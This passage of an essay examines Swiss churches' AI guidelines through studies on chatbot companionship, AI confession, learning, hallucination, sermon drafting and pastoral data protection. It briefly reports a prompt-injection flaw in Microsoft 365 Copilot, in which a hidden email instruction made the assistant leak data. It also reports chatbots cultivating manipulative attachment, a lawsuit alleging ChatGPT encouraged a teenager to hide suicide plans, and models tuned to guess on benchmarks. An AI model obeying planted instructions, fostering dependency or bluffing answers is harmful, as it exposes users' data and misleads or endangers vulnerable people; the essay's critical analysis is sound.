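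Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the cause. In trials with 3,532 participants, they adjusted the inner workings of a language model to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but their attachment grew and they wanted more AI companionship in future. A month of extensive use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health. Wanting something more while liking it less is also seen in addiction, but four weeks is too short to call this addiction.

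In *Chatbots et solitude*, an editorial in a French-language Christian magazine, Métreau (2026) cites a study in which writing to a stranger relieved loneliness better than writing to a kindly chatbot. This is very probably an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia. They assigned about 300 first-year students to exchange messages every day for two weeks with a random fellow student or with a supportive chatbot, or to write a short diary entry. Messaging a fellow student reduced loneliness, but messaging the chatbot did no better than writing the diary entry.

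This result supports guideline 2 only if "bodily experience" is understood broadly, to include written contact with a friend who eats, gets ill and can visit in person. The students were typing, so they had no more bodily contact with the stranger than with the chatbot. The benefit apparently came from having a person at the other end, perhaps one they might run into on campus.

All of these experiments used models much weaker than today's. Better models will probably give better advice and may be harder to stop talking to. It is not clear that they would leave people less lonely.

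Companies also have a reason to encourage attachment. In April 2026, Oliver Dürr, director of the Center for Faith & Society at the University of Fribourg, spoke about this to an ethics board of the Communion of Protestant Churches in Europe (CPCE). According to CPCE's *AI, Responsibility, and the Church's Role in Protecting Human Relationships* (2026), he warned about firms that depend on relationship bots for revenue and engage young people in ways that can be manipulative. Barone's *As people turn to AI for spiritual guidance* reports that experts gave a similar warning about emotional dependency in September 2026.

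People who are attached to a chatbot are also hurt when the product changes. In *Religious apps and AI*, the Zurich anthropologist Singler (2026) asks, "What use is a god in your pocket if he no longer answers?" When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days. People also lose pastors, who move away or die, but members of a congregation can say goodbye to them and usually still have one another.

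### Why the German bishops ruled out confession to an AI

On 30 September 2026, at their assembly in Fulda, the German Catholic bishops said that AI will not administer sacraments. Kathpress' *Deutsche Bischöfe schließen KI-Beichte aus* reports that Cardinal Reinhard Marx of Munich said sacraments happen only between human beings, never between a human being and a machine. He did not elaborate there, but Catholic doctrine contains a fuller argument.

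In confession, a penitent tells his sins to a priest, who absolves him. Catholics believe that Christ forgives through the priest's words, and canon law allows only a priest with the proper authority to speak them. A chatbot can produce the sentence "I absolve you", but it is not a priest, so Father Justin's absolutions were void, however sorry the users were. The priest must also be physically present. In 2021 the head of the Vatican court responsible for questions of confession said that absolution by telephone was probably invalid, even from a real priest.

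Marx's phrase "between one human being and another" is looser than the rule for confession, perhaps because it has to cover all seven Catholic sacraments. In an emergency anyone may baptise, even a non-Christian, if they use water and intend to do what the church does. Only a human being can baptise, because the person doing it must be capable of that intention. A chatbot could not hear a confession even if it listened well and gave wiser counsel than any priest.

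The Swiss guidelines can't rest on this argument, because the five bodies disagree about sacraments. The Bishops' Conference and the Christian Catholic Church recognise seven. The Reformed churches recognise baptism and the Lord's Supper but not confession, and they hold that any Christian may assure another of God's forgiveness. Many free churches avoid the word "sacrament", and the Salvation Army celebrates none. Even on communion, the Reformed treat the question as less settled than Marx does. Schlag, for example, recently prepared a session on "digital communion" and had ChatGPT list arguments for and against it.

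Pastoral care needs a separate argument from absolution, which a person either receives or does not, because care is a matter of degree. A chatbot can be a fairly good listener, remind a widow of her doctor's appointment, or help a carer find words for a difficult letter. Spiro Mavrias, who heads the AI project office of Zurich's Reformed church, wants pastoral conversations to remain between people, but he offers carers a bot that invents scenarios so that they can practise for them. The Austrian bishops took a similar position in November, allowing AI only a supporting role in both sacraments and pastoral care, according to EWTN News' *Austrian bishops adopt first rules for AI in the Church* (2026).

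### People with nobody else to talk to

Many people who confide in a chatbot would otherwise talk to nobody. A man lying awake at three in the morning after his wife's funeral, for example, will not call his pastor. Schlag concedes that AI is available 24 hours a day and endlessly patient, and that pastoral carers can hardly keep up. He also says that people find it hard to contact a pastor and rarely do.

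Shame strengthens the case because it can keep people from confiding in another person. In an experiment published in 2014, Gale Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues found that people told a virtual interviewer more when they believed a computer, rather than a person, was running it. Some people also have good reason to avoid clergy. In 2023 historians at the University of Zurich documented 1,002 cases of sexual abuse in the Swiss Catholic Church since 1950, and it would be wrong to tell those victims that they ought to seek the bodily presence of a priest.

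Switzerland already has a helpline that partly answers this objection. Die Dargebotene Hand, on the number 143, is open around the clock, and people can call without giving their names, or write instead. This lets them reach a human being at any hour and removes much of the problem of shame. A volunteer on the phone isn't bodily present in the narrow sense, but the voice comes from a body, and the volunteer is also awake in the middle of the night.

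A chatbot can give a suicidal user a helpline number, but it cannot go to their home. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to hide his plans from his family, and OpenAI denies responsibility.

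This doesn't fully answer the objection. Most people who can't sleep are not in danger, some will never ring a helpline, and a chatbot may help them. Guideline 2 gives no reason to take it away from them, but it does give a parish reason to ask whether the chatbot leads people towards company or keeps them from it. A bot on a parish website that offers to arrange a visit would pass that test, but one that asks lonely people to subscribe for more time with "Jesus" would not.

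But the offer of a visit helps only if somebody comes. An old woman who can't leave her flat and has outlived her friends has no human company for a chatbot to replace. If the churches believe that relationships depend on bodily experience, they owe her a visitor, which costs far more than a chatbot.

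## Learning and truth

Guideline 3, *Persönlichkeitsbildung lässt sich nicht delegieren* ("Personal development cannot be delegated"), concerns what people have to do themselves to develop their character. Guideline 5 is *Wahrheit braucht Prüfung und Transparenz* ("Truth needs checking and transparency"). Press reports again give only the headlines, so applying the guidelines to a school or a pulpit takes interpretation.

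### Bildung

The word *Bildung* comes from *Bild*, "image". Medieval mystics used older forms of the word to describe how the soul takes on the image of God. Around 1800 Wilhelm von Humboldt, who reformed Prussia's schools, used it to describe how people develop their powers by engaging with the world. In *Menschenbild und Menschenbildung*, Haslinger warns against making a single picture of the human being the standard for everyone's *Bildung*.

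Books and search engines can spare people from memorising much knowledge, but nothing can spare them the work of developing as a person. A pupil who has a chatbot write her essay on courage has delegated only the essay, because she did no thinking about courage and the chatbot's text did not change her. On this reading, guideline 3 is true, and the danger is that people forget it.

The churches may also have had parents and teachers in mind. Parents can delegate this work to other people, as they do when they send their children to school and confirmation class, so the churches would then mean that adults should not leave it to a machine. Jarzombek-Guth, the project leader for Protestant schools, takes roughly this view in *Was ist evangelisch an KI?*. Besides judgement and relationships, he wants schools to keep the experience of not knowing. Developers train generative AI to reach a finished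 answer quickly, he says, whereas education also depends on doubt, searching and provisional answers. A teacher can tell a chatbot to ask questions instead of answering them, but a tired teenager probably won't do this.

### Results and practice

Some tasks are worth doing for their result. A parish treasurer would be delighted to find the annual accounts already finished and correct. But a girl learning the cello would gain nothing from being handed a perfect recording of her piece, because she wants to be able to play it. School essays are like cello practice, since teachers assign them so that pupils learn by writing, not because they need the essays.

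Whether someone should use AI for a task can depend on whether they need to learn to do it themselves. A refugee who needs a letter to her landlord by Friday should use whatever tool writes good German, but her son should write such letters himself because he has to learn how. Some kinds of effort also aren't worth preserving. Schools stopped teaching pupils to use slide rules, with no apparent harm to their character. Guideline 3 doesn't settle which skills a person still needs, and the churches would have to argue for each one.

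The treasurer can tell that the accounts are correct only because he has spent years doing accounts. His successor, who has always had software do them, may not notice a wrong entry. People often learn to check work by doing it themselves, so guideline 5 depends on guideline 3.

### What AI help does to learning

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment on this at a Turkish high school and published it in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. The researchers randomly assigned some classes to work with books and notes alone, some to use a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some to use a tutor version. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, but the tutor had the correct solutions and instructions from teachers to give hints without revealing the answer.

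During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils with books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than pupils who had used books, and they did not realise that they had learned less. The tutor group did about as well as the group with books, despite its lead in practice.

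Adults at work show a similar pattern. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need for checking an AI's work. The AI group was not significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who let it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so they may simply have been keener to learn.

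AI can also teach well. Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson in class and one at home with a carefully designed AI tutor. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. They were strong students, and the test came right after the lesson.

These experiments fit guideline 3 fairly well. AI help harmed learning when it replaced the learner's own effort, and did much less harm or none when it guided that effort. Stronger models won't necessarily help, because a chatbot that solves every problem correctly gives pupils even less reason to try. But the experiments tested mathematics, programming and physics over hours or weeks, and no one has yet measured how ten years of using chatbots affects someone's personality.

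Kirchschläger, the ethicist who objected to the AI Jesus in Lucerne, wants no AI in classrooms. Kromp (2026), in *Peter G. Kirchschläger*, links this demand to his warning that technology companies want to control humanity. That argument is about power, so the learning experiments neither support nor refute it. As a policy for learning, a complete ban would protect pupils from the ordinary chatbot but also deprive them of a tutor like the one at Harvard.

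### The German initiative for children

On 14 October 2026, two days after the Swiss guidelines appeared, churches in Germany launched the initiative *KI kindgerecht!* ("Child-appropriate AI!"). According to Christian Daily International's *German churches launch initiative calling for child-appropriate AI standards* (2026), the partners are the Evangelical Church in Germany (EKD), the church and society department in the secretariat of the German Bishops' Conference, the Protestant media agency GEP, and Seitenstark, a network of children's websites. They call for quality standards, a code of conduct for developers and new legal duties for companies that provide AI products children use. The launch followed a June report in which experts appointed by the federal government made 56 recommendations for keeping minors safe on the internet. EWTN News' *German bishops join initiative for 'child-friendly'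 artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Catholic side cited Pope Leo XIV's call to defend human dignity.

The Germans direct their demands at companies, whereas guideline 3 reads more like advice to learners and the people raising them. The Turkish experiment supports the German approach. Two chatbots built on the same model had different effects because they were given different instructions. Few children will choose the version that withholds the answer, so someone else has to make that choice, and the provider is best placed to do so.

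Standards that cover only sexual content, manipulation and data would not address guideline 3, because a chatbot could meet them and still do a child's homework. A voluntary code is also least effective with companies that profit from keeping children online longer, so much depends on whether the partners get the legislation they want.

### Why chatbots state falsehoods fluently

Guideline 5 calls for both checking and transparency, which people easily confuse. Checking establishes whether a statement is true. Transparency, in the sense that matters most to a parish, means telling people that AI helped to produce a text. A text can meet either demand without meeting the other, as when a pastor hides AI's role in writing an accurate text. The US Catholic bishops' *10 Essential Steps for Keeping Artificial Intelligence at the Service of Humanity* lists defending truth and ensuring transparency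 and accountability as separate steps.

Checking is necessary because a chatbot's false answers can be as fluent as its true ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains how such errors arise. Spelling follows rules that a model can learn from countless examples, but no rule predicts a little-known person's birthday. If the date occurs only once in the training text, the model can produce a plausible date but has hardly any basis for choosing the right one. The paper derives a rough lower limit on errors from this. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data occur just once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

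A model could still answer "I don't know", but common tests discourage that. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing a date correctly. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess earns 0.3 points on average. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore get models that guess. If the test instead deducts a point for each wrong answer, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so "I don't know" scores better. In general, a deduction of *t*/(1 − *t*) points makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above *t*. For example, to discourage guesses with less than a 75% chance of being right, a test has to deduct three points for each wrong answer.

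### What the error rates measure

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this habit with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer.

A rate of 60% would mean that a chatbot gives wrong answers to 60% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly and declines the rest, not that 60% of its answers are false. A hypothetical model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a rate of 60% would give wrong answers to 180 of the other 300 and decline 120, so about a fifth of its answers would be wrong. A second model that answers only 400 correctly but has a rate of 5% would give 30 wrong answers and decline 570 questions, so only about 7% of its answers would be wrong. The second model is safer for someone who won't check, even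 though it answers fewer questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, the best possible.

The questions are harder than most that a parish office asks, so errors should be rarer in everyday use. A parish comparing chatbots should still look at both this rate and the share of correct answers.

Looking things up improves AI assistants' answers less than one might hope. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters, including Switzerland's SRF, assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, and in 31% the sources were missing, misleading or wrong. The assistants dated from spring 2025 and today's are better, but a link beneath an answer still doesn't show that the source supports it. How much checking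 is enough depends on the stakes. A polling date needs more checking than a hymn number because a mistake can make someone miss a vote.

Newsrooms have had to turn this into working rules. SWI swissinfo.ch's *AI Guidelines* (2025) bar journalists from using AI as their only research tool and leave critical review, further research and interviews to them. A parish magazine could adopt that rule unchanged.

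### Disclosing the use of AI

In thirteen experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted others less when those others disclosed using AI for their work. Keystone-SDA's *Swiss media adopt a code of conduct on AI* (2026) likewise mentions various studies in which the Swiss public was sceptical of content made with AI. People who hide their use of AI avoid this loss of trust unless someone finds out, but Schilke and Reimann found that being exposed by others damaged trust even more than disclosing it themselves.

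Software can't reliably detect undisclosed use of AI. Ziehli (2026) reports in *Détecteurs d'IA fiables?* that a detector classified Victor Hugo's poem "Demain, dès l'aube" as AI-generated when a single line was missing. A church council that ran its pastor's sermons through such a program could easily accuse the pastor wrongly.

Disclosure rules differ in what they cover. The Swiss Press Council wants journalists to cite, in the usual way, material that AI has taken from existing sources, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Switzerland’s Press Council advises caution with AI*. This is hard when a chatbot doesn't show where a sentence came from. The EU's AI Act requires AI content to be labelled, a duty expected to apply from 2 August 2026, according to heise online's *Swiss media industry adopts AI code*. The Act exempts texts on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed them and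 someone takes editorial responsibility. EU lawmakers evidently thought that readers need a label less when somebody answers for the text.

Alliance Presse, the publisher of the magazine *Christianisme Aujourd'hui*, uses a general notice to inform readers about its use of AI. *Intelligence artificielle et presse chrétienne* (Schmidt, 2026) explains which tasks the company gives to AI and states that people write its articles. A parish could publish a similar notice on its website instead of labelling each announcement.

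### A sermon drafted by a chatbot

Suppose a pastor has had three funerals in a week and on Friday evening still has no sermon for Sunday. The text is Jeremiah 29, a letter to the Judeans deported to Babylon, in which God promises them a future and a hope. She asks a chatbot for a comforting twelve-minute sermon. The draft is warm and well constructed. It opens with "a woman from our congregation" who recently found new courage, and it ends with Martin Luther saying that if the world were to end tomorrow, he would still plant an apple tree today. The line suits the letter because Jeremiah tells the exiles to plant gardens.

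Luther probably never said it. The earliest known record of the saying is a German pastor's letter from October 1944. Preachers have repeated it for decades, and a model trained on their sermons will repeat it too, so the pastor has to check every quotation, date and Bible reference. She also has to cut the story of the woman with new courage, because she knows that the chatbot made it up. Telling it as something that happened would be a lie, even with a note about AI in the service sheet.

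It is harder to check whose theology the draft contains. Schlag, the Zurich theologian, told reformiert. about a colleague who asked a chatbot for literature on a theological topic and received only works by American theologians of the late nineteenth century, with a clearly evangelical slant. Schlag suggests connecting a chatbot to a defined collection, such as Karl Barth's *Church Dogmatics*, so that users know where its answers come from. The choice of sources matters beyond sermons, because about half of the pastors and deacons in the French-speaking survey by Réformés.ch habitually use AI for biblical research.

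What the pastor has to disclose depends on what her listeners assume. Nobody expects her to mention a commentary or a spelling checker, so she doesn't need to mention a chatbot that shortened three sentences either. But her listeners do assume that she worked out for herself what to tell them about Jeremiah, so she should tell them if the chatbot did that.

She could reply that preachers have long borrowed sermons. Augustine allowed those who spoke well but wrote poorly to memorize other people's sermons, and Luther published model sermons partly for pastors who could not write good ones. Reformed doctrine also seems to support her view. The Zurich reformer Heinrich Bullinger wrote in the Second Helvetic Confession that the preaching of God's word is God's word, even when the preacher is a sinner. If a sermon's worth doesn't depend on the preacher's virtue, it is not obvious why it should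 depend on the preacher's effort.

Schlag nevertheless considers sermons the least suitable use of AI in the church. He argues that the texts lack experiences that only people can have and recount, and that pastors, as servants of the divine word, have to wrestle with its interpretation. He also finds that AI smooths over real ambivalence. When his team asked ChatGPT for texts and pictures about love of one's neighbour, it depicted a harmonious world far from reality, and they had to prompt it again several times.

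Jeremiah 29 is a good test of this. One verse before the promise, God announces that the exile will last seventy years, so most of the adults who heard the letter would die in Babylon. In the previous chapter, the prophet Hananiah promises that the exile will end within two years, and Jeremiah calls him a liar. A comforting sermon that leaves out the seventy years is close to Hananiah's message. A current model would very probably mention them if the pastor asked, so the complaint about smoothness may not last. But she has to notice that something is wrong with the comfort before she can ask. She also has to decide what the seventy years mean for the widower from Thursday's funeral, who will hear the sermon.

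If she skips this, she will also find it harder to stand by her sermon. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without tools. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with two of the 18 who wrote without tools. The study is small, and people can be expected to forget sentences they did not write. But a pastor should remember her sermon well enough to answer a parishioner who asks at the church door what she meant by hope.

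The loss also builds up over the years. A pastor who writes forty sermons a year has to argue with the Bible forty times, and this probably does more for her pastoral care than any single sermon does for the congregation. In *We don’t want to lose the Holy Spirit*, Mbah reports that Chris Goswami, who founded the AI Christian Partnership and wants churches to engage with AI, fears such a loss of skills. Pope Leo XIV has told priests not to use AI for their homilies. The Austrian bishops allow it a supporting role in preaching, EWTN News reports.

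Mavrias, who runs the Zurich church's AI office, considers AI legitimate at least as a writing aid if it brings a real gain, such as a better phrase or more time for people in the parish. The congregation has an interest in the result, since a dull sermon that took the pastor two days does little for its listeners. She might have spent those days visiting parishioners, but the argument works only if she uses the time saved that way.

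The two men disagree less than it seems, because Schlag accepts help with ideas and structure and mainly wants the preacher's own thinking to begin as early as possible. This suggests that the pastor could first read the chapter, write down what troubles her about it and make a rough draft, and then ask the chatbot where the argument is weak and which sentences are too long. If she can't manage that on a Friday evening after three funerals, she could do what Augustine allowed and read out a colleague's sermon, giving the colleague's name.

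## Personal data and pastoral confidentiality

Guideline 7, *Menschen sind mehr als ihre Daten* ("People are more than their data"), probably means both that nobody should reduce a person to a profile and that churches should protect the data they hold about people. The most concrete rule in the press reports is about data protection, specifically pastoral confidentiality.

### Profiles

A profile is a set of data about one person from which somebody draws conclusions, and a little data can be enough. Michal Kosinski and colleagues (2013) built a model that used only the pages Facebook users had "liked". Given one Christian and one Muslim, it could tell which was which 82% of the time. Users of religious chatbots reveal more than that. In the University of Lucerne's *Artificial intelligence cannot provide pastoral care* (2024), the ethicist Kirchschläger warns that religious AI systems also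 collect what people believe and hope for, which increases the risk of manipulation.

Guideline 7 works better as a moral claim than as a claim about accuracy. A profile describes what someone has done so far, and churches that preach repentance have to believe that people can change. Saying that profiles are always inaccurate is a weak defence, because Wu Youyou, Kosinski and David Stillwell found in 2015 that a computer with about 300 of a person's likes predicted the person's answers to a personality questionnaire better than their spouse did.

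Data protection doesn't prevent this kind of reduction. A church aid agency might use software to score applicants for emergency money, with their consent, correct data and good encryption. A mother could still get nothing because of her score, without anyone asking why she had missed her rent. Article 21 of the Federal Act on Data Protection partly helps her. An organisation generally has to tell people when a purely automated decision seriously affects them, and they can ask for a person to review it. Conversely, a parish that accidentally publishes the names in its bereavement group harms those people even if nobody builds a profile of them.

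### The wording of the confidentiality rule

According to Christian Daily International's English paraphrase, the rule prohibits entering information covered by pastoral confidentiality "into any AI system". The press reports don't quote the German sentence, so "any" may be the journalist's word. If the churches did write "any", their rule is stricter than Swiss law.

### What Swiss law requires

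Article 321 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* makes it an offence for clergy, lawyers, doctors and several other professions to disclose secrets that people confided to them or that they learned in their work. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison. The duty also binds their assistants, probably including a parish secretary who types a pastor's letters, and it continues after they leave the job. The article doesn't define "clergy". It presumably covers the Catholic lay theologians who do much of the pastoral care in Swiss parishes, at least as assistants. It is less certain whether it covers a free-church elder who has another job during the week and visits the sick on Saturdays.

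Disclosing a secret means giving an outsider access to it, even if that person also has a duty of silence. Disclosure is lawful if the person concerned consents or the pastor's superior or supervisory authority gives written permission. Only wilful disclosure is punishable, but Swiss law counts it as wilful if someone realises that disclosure is possible and accepts it. A pastor who knows that a chatbot sends text to a company therefore can't easily claim not to have known. Lawyers disagree about whether someone at the company must actually read the text for the offence to be complete.

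An IT company can arguably count as an assistant if a contract binds it to secrecy. Many doctors and law firms justify using outside IT services this way. The argument is weaker for a company abroad, and a free chatbot account normally comes with no such contract.

The *Swiss Criminal Procedure Code* (2007) also allows clergy to refuse to testify about what people confide to them, unless they have a duty to report it or the person releases them from secrecy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pointed out in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT have no comparable protection and that a court could make his company hand them over.

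Data protection law covers much more than secrets. The Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act on Data Protection* applies to private persons and federal bodies, so it covers free churches, which are usually private associations. Most Reformed and Catholic parishes are public bodies under cantonal law, so they generally fall under cantonal data protection laws, which have similar principles.

Article 5 of the *Data Protection Act* defines personal data as any information about an identified or identifiable person. It classes data on religious views or activities as sensitive, along with data on health and the private sphere. Almost all the data in a parish office is therefore sensitive. Even a list of who comes to church is sensitive, although anyone at the service can see who is there.

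According to Mondaq's *Does the Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP) require a legal basis*, passing sensitive data to a third party infringes the person's rights unless it is justified, for example by consent, an overriding interest or a legal obligation. A contractor that processes data only on the parish's instructions generally doesn't count as a third party, but the Act doesn't allow the parish to use one where a duty of secrecy forbids it. Under Article 62 of the *Federal Act on Data Protection*, people who wilfully disclose secret personal data that they needed for their profession can be fined up to 250,000 francs. This can apply to professionals whom Article 321 doesn't list.

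Prosecutors pursue either offence only if the victim files a complaint. The FDPIC, the federal data protection commissioner, notes that people may ask whether an organisation is processing their data but must take action themselves. People who don't know that their pastor uses a chatbot are unlikely to ask.

### What happens to text typed into a chatbot

When a pastor pastes notes into a free chatbot account, the browser encrypts them and sends them to the provider's data centre, often in another country. The encryption protects the notes from eavesdroppers on the way, but the provider then decrypts them because language models in ordinary use can't work on encrypted text. fxneumann (2026), in *Bayernoffensive*, a weekly review of data protection in the German churches, mentions a preprint that found various AI providers also share data with third parties.

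The provider usually stores the notes and the reply in the user's chat history. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to remove a deleted chat within 30 days, but in May a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright suit ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have erased. The order remained in force until September.

People may also read the notes. Providers use software to scan conversations for misuse, and employees or contractors can check those it flags. Others read samples to improve the product. Google has told users of its Gemini chatbot not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Under its 2025 terms, it kept reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

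Finally, the provider may use the notes to train later models. In 2025 OpenAI did this with chats from private accounts unless the user objected. Anthropic began asking private users to choose that year, and kept the chats of those who agreed for up to five years. Both companies excluded business customers by default. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers and doesn't store the text as a separate record, so nobody can simply delete the text from the finished model. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2021) got the early model GPT-2 to reproduce real people's names, phone numbers and addresses, some of which appeared in only one training document.

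A parishioner's secret is more likely to be exposed by a stolen password, a court order or a reviewer who happens to know the village than by a chatbot repeating it to her neighbour, which is very unlikely.

### A pastor's notes on a visit

A 71-year-old widow tells her pastor that her late husband, the village baker, used to hit her. She asks whether she has to forgive him, and she doesn't want her son to know. The pastor writes this down and would like advice before his next visit.

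If a pastor pastes notes about a parishioner into a free chatbot account without asking her, he breaks the churches' rule and very probably the law. He could instead ask a general question, such as what theologians have written about forgiving the dead, which reveals nothing about her.

If he uses a business account whose contract guarantees secrecy and rules out training on his data, he may be within the law, but the rule still forbids it. The churches would have to explain why he may store his notes with Microsoft, as many offices do, but may not have Microsoft's AI assistant summarise them. One good reason is that an assistant creates new ways for data to escape. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data by sending one email with hidden instructions, which the assistant followed without the user clicking on anything.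 Microsoft fixed the flaw, but a similar one in an AI agent could do more damage, and the churches' strictness seems justified here.

### The same notes without names

Properly anonymised notes are no longer personal data and don't reveal anyone's secret, but removing the names is rarely enough. "A baker's widow, 71, with one son" identifies her to anyone in the village. The provider also knows whose account it is, and if the pastor used the same account a year earlier to draft the baker's funeral sermon, the provider could link the notes to her.

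In its 2010 *Logistep* judgment, the Federal Supreme Court held that a person isn't identifiable if finding out who they are would take more effort than anyone could be expected to make. That effort is shrinking, because AI agents can search the web for matching details in minutes.

The Evangelical Alliance's leaflet on each.ch bars entering names, birth dates, phone numbers, address lists and financial reports into AI, whether in a typed question or an attached document. A pastor could follow that list and still reveal a widow's identity by describing their conversation. The joint rule prevents this if it covers the content of the conversation as well as identifying details.

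Whether it does is a matter of interpretation. Pastors have long discussed anonymised cases with colleagues and supervisors, and the churches surely don't want to stop that. But colleagues in a supervision group have promised confidentiality, and they don't keep a searchable copy. The pastor is also a poor judge of whether his notes are anonymous enough, because he wants to use them. It would be safer to invent a different case that raises the same question about forgiveness.

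### A model on the parish's own computer

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the smaller ones run on a good office computer without an internet connection. If the pastor runs one this way, no outsider gets the notes, so he discloses nothing under Article 321. He still has to keep the computer secure, as he would if he wrote the notes in a word processor.

A rule against "any AI system" also forbids AI that runs locally. That is hard to justify by data protection alone, because the notes are already on the same hard disk. The best argument for it is that many programs that look local send some requests to a server, and few parish secretaries could tell which ones do. A ban without exceptions also makes little difference to most clergy, since few of those in the Réformés.ch survey use AI for spiritual care.

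Since 2021, canon 1386 of Catholic law has made it an offence to record a confession with a technical device, even if the secret never gets out. The widow might likewise object to a machine processing her story, wherever the machine is located, because she chose to tell a person.

Taken literally, however, the rule is impossible to follow. The Evangelical Alliance's broad definition of AI would include spam filters and a phone's word suggestions, so a pastor who answered a parishioner's worried email would break the rule. The churches presumably mean generative AI, and they should say so. They could also let a church with competent IT staff approve a local model for confidential notes.

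### Automatic transcription of a meeting

A video-meeting program that writes the minutes can record confidential information without anyone typing it in. A church council might turn it on for a discussion of the roof and leave it running when the pastor explains why a family needs help with its rent. If he learned this in pastoral care, he needed the family's permission even to tell the council. The program also transcribes what he said, and the transcript may go to a company's server and then by email to absent members.

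Article 179ter of the Criminal Code requires a participant who records a private conversation to get the consent of the others. But the council members can consent only to the recording of their own words, not on behalf of the family, who are not in the room. The rule will therefore prevent such accidents only if "entering" information includes speaking near a microphone.

Transcription can also put false statements on record. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper and found that about 1% of its transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, some violent. Newer systems are probably better, but an invented sentence about a family's troubles could stay in the minutes for years. A council can avoid these risks by switching off the program before discussing individual people and having someone take notes by hand.

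### Data rules in Hanover and Augsburg

European data protection law allows churches to keep their own comprehensive data protection rules, and the large German churches have their own laws and supervisory authorities. The Protestant churches also have a 2009 law on pastoral secrecy. It requires those who offer pastoral care by technical means to keep it as confidential as possible, which leaves room for judgement.

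The Landeskirche Hannovers (2026), a Protestant regional church, also avoids an absolute ban in its rule on data minimisation. Staff should collect only the data they need and anonymise them wherever possible, but not at the expense of fairness or security. This exception makes sense, because a church that deletes everyone's age, for example, can no longer check whether a program disadvantages old people. The rule suits membership statistics better than the widow's story, which the pastor could hardly anonymise without losing the details he wants advice about.

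In the Catholic diocese of Augsburg, under an ordinance in force since 1 October 2026, the IT department and an AI officer assess each AI system and draw up a list of permitted ones, as fxneumann reports. Staff may use freely available tools only after approval and for listed purposes. The staff representatives must agree before the diocese introduces a high-risk system, so the ordinance protects employees as well as parishioners.

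Augsburg's method could solve the problem of the local model, because experts would check whether it really stays offline. But a diocese would still need something like the Swiss rule, because approving a system doesn't settle which confidences a pastor may enter into it. Assessing systems also takes specialists, and a free church with eighty members has no IT department or AI officer. A short, simple ban will probably protect its members better.

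## Human control, power and environmental cost

Guidelines 4, 6, 8 and 9 concern public life more than the individual or the parish office. Press reports again give only the headlines.

### Who writes history

Guideline 4, *Nicht die Technik schreibt die Geschichte* ("It is not technology that writes history"), reads most naturally as a denial of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies can only adapt to it. Few people dispute the milder view that inventions push societies in certain directions. The printing press, for example, helped the Reformation.

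The headline leaves open who does write history. Christians have traditionally answered that God governs it, but the churches presumably mean people, since other guidelines call for checking, participation and limits, which people have to provide.

Guideline 4 is worded as a factual claim that people steer AI, but the churches probably mean it as a demand that people do so. The demand makes sense only if people can steer AI but might fail to.

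People in Switzerland have steered technology before, at least for a while. The canton of Graubünden banned cars in 1900, and its voters upheld the ban in repeated referendums until 1925, when cars were common elsewhere and hoteliers feared losing guests. In 2005, Swiss voters approved a moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, which parliament has kept extending.

Swiss voters have a harder time controlling AI than roads or farming. A canton controls its roads, and inspectors can visit a field, but companies train the leading models abroad and deliver them over the internet. Swiss rules can determine how a hospital in Chur uses a model, but they hardly influence what the next model will be able to do. Most of the people who steer AI work for a few companies in the United States and China.

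These companies may benefit if the public believes in determinism. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises technology "prophets" who present superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. Voters who believe this will see little point in regulation. But showing who gains from the prediction doesn't show that it is false.

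### Will institutions set the pace?

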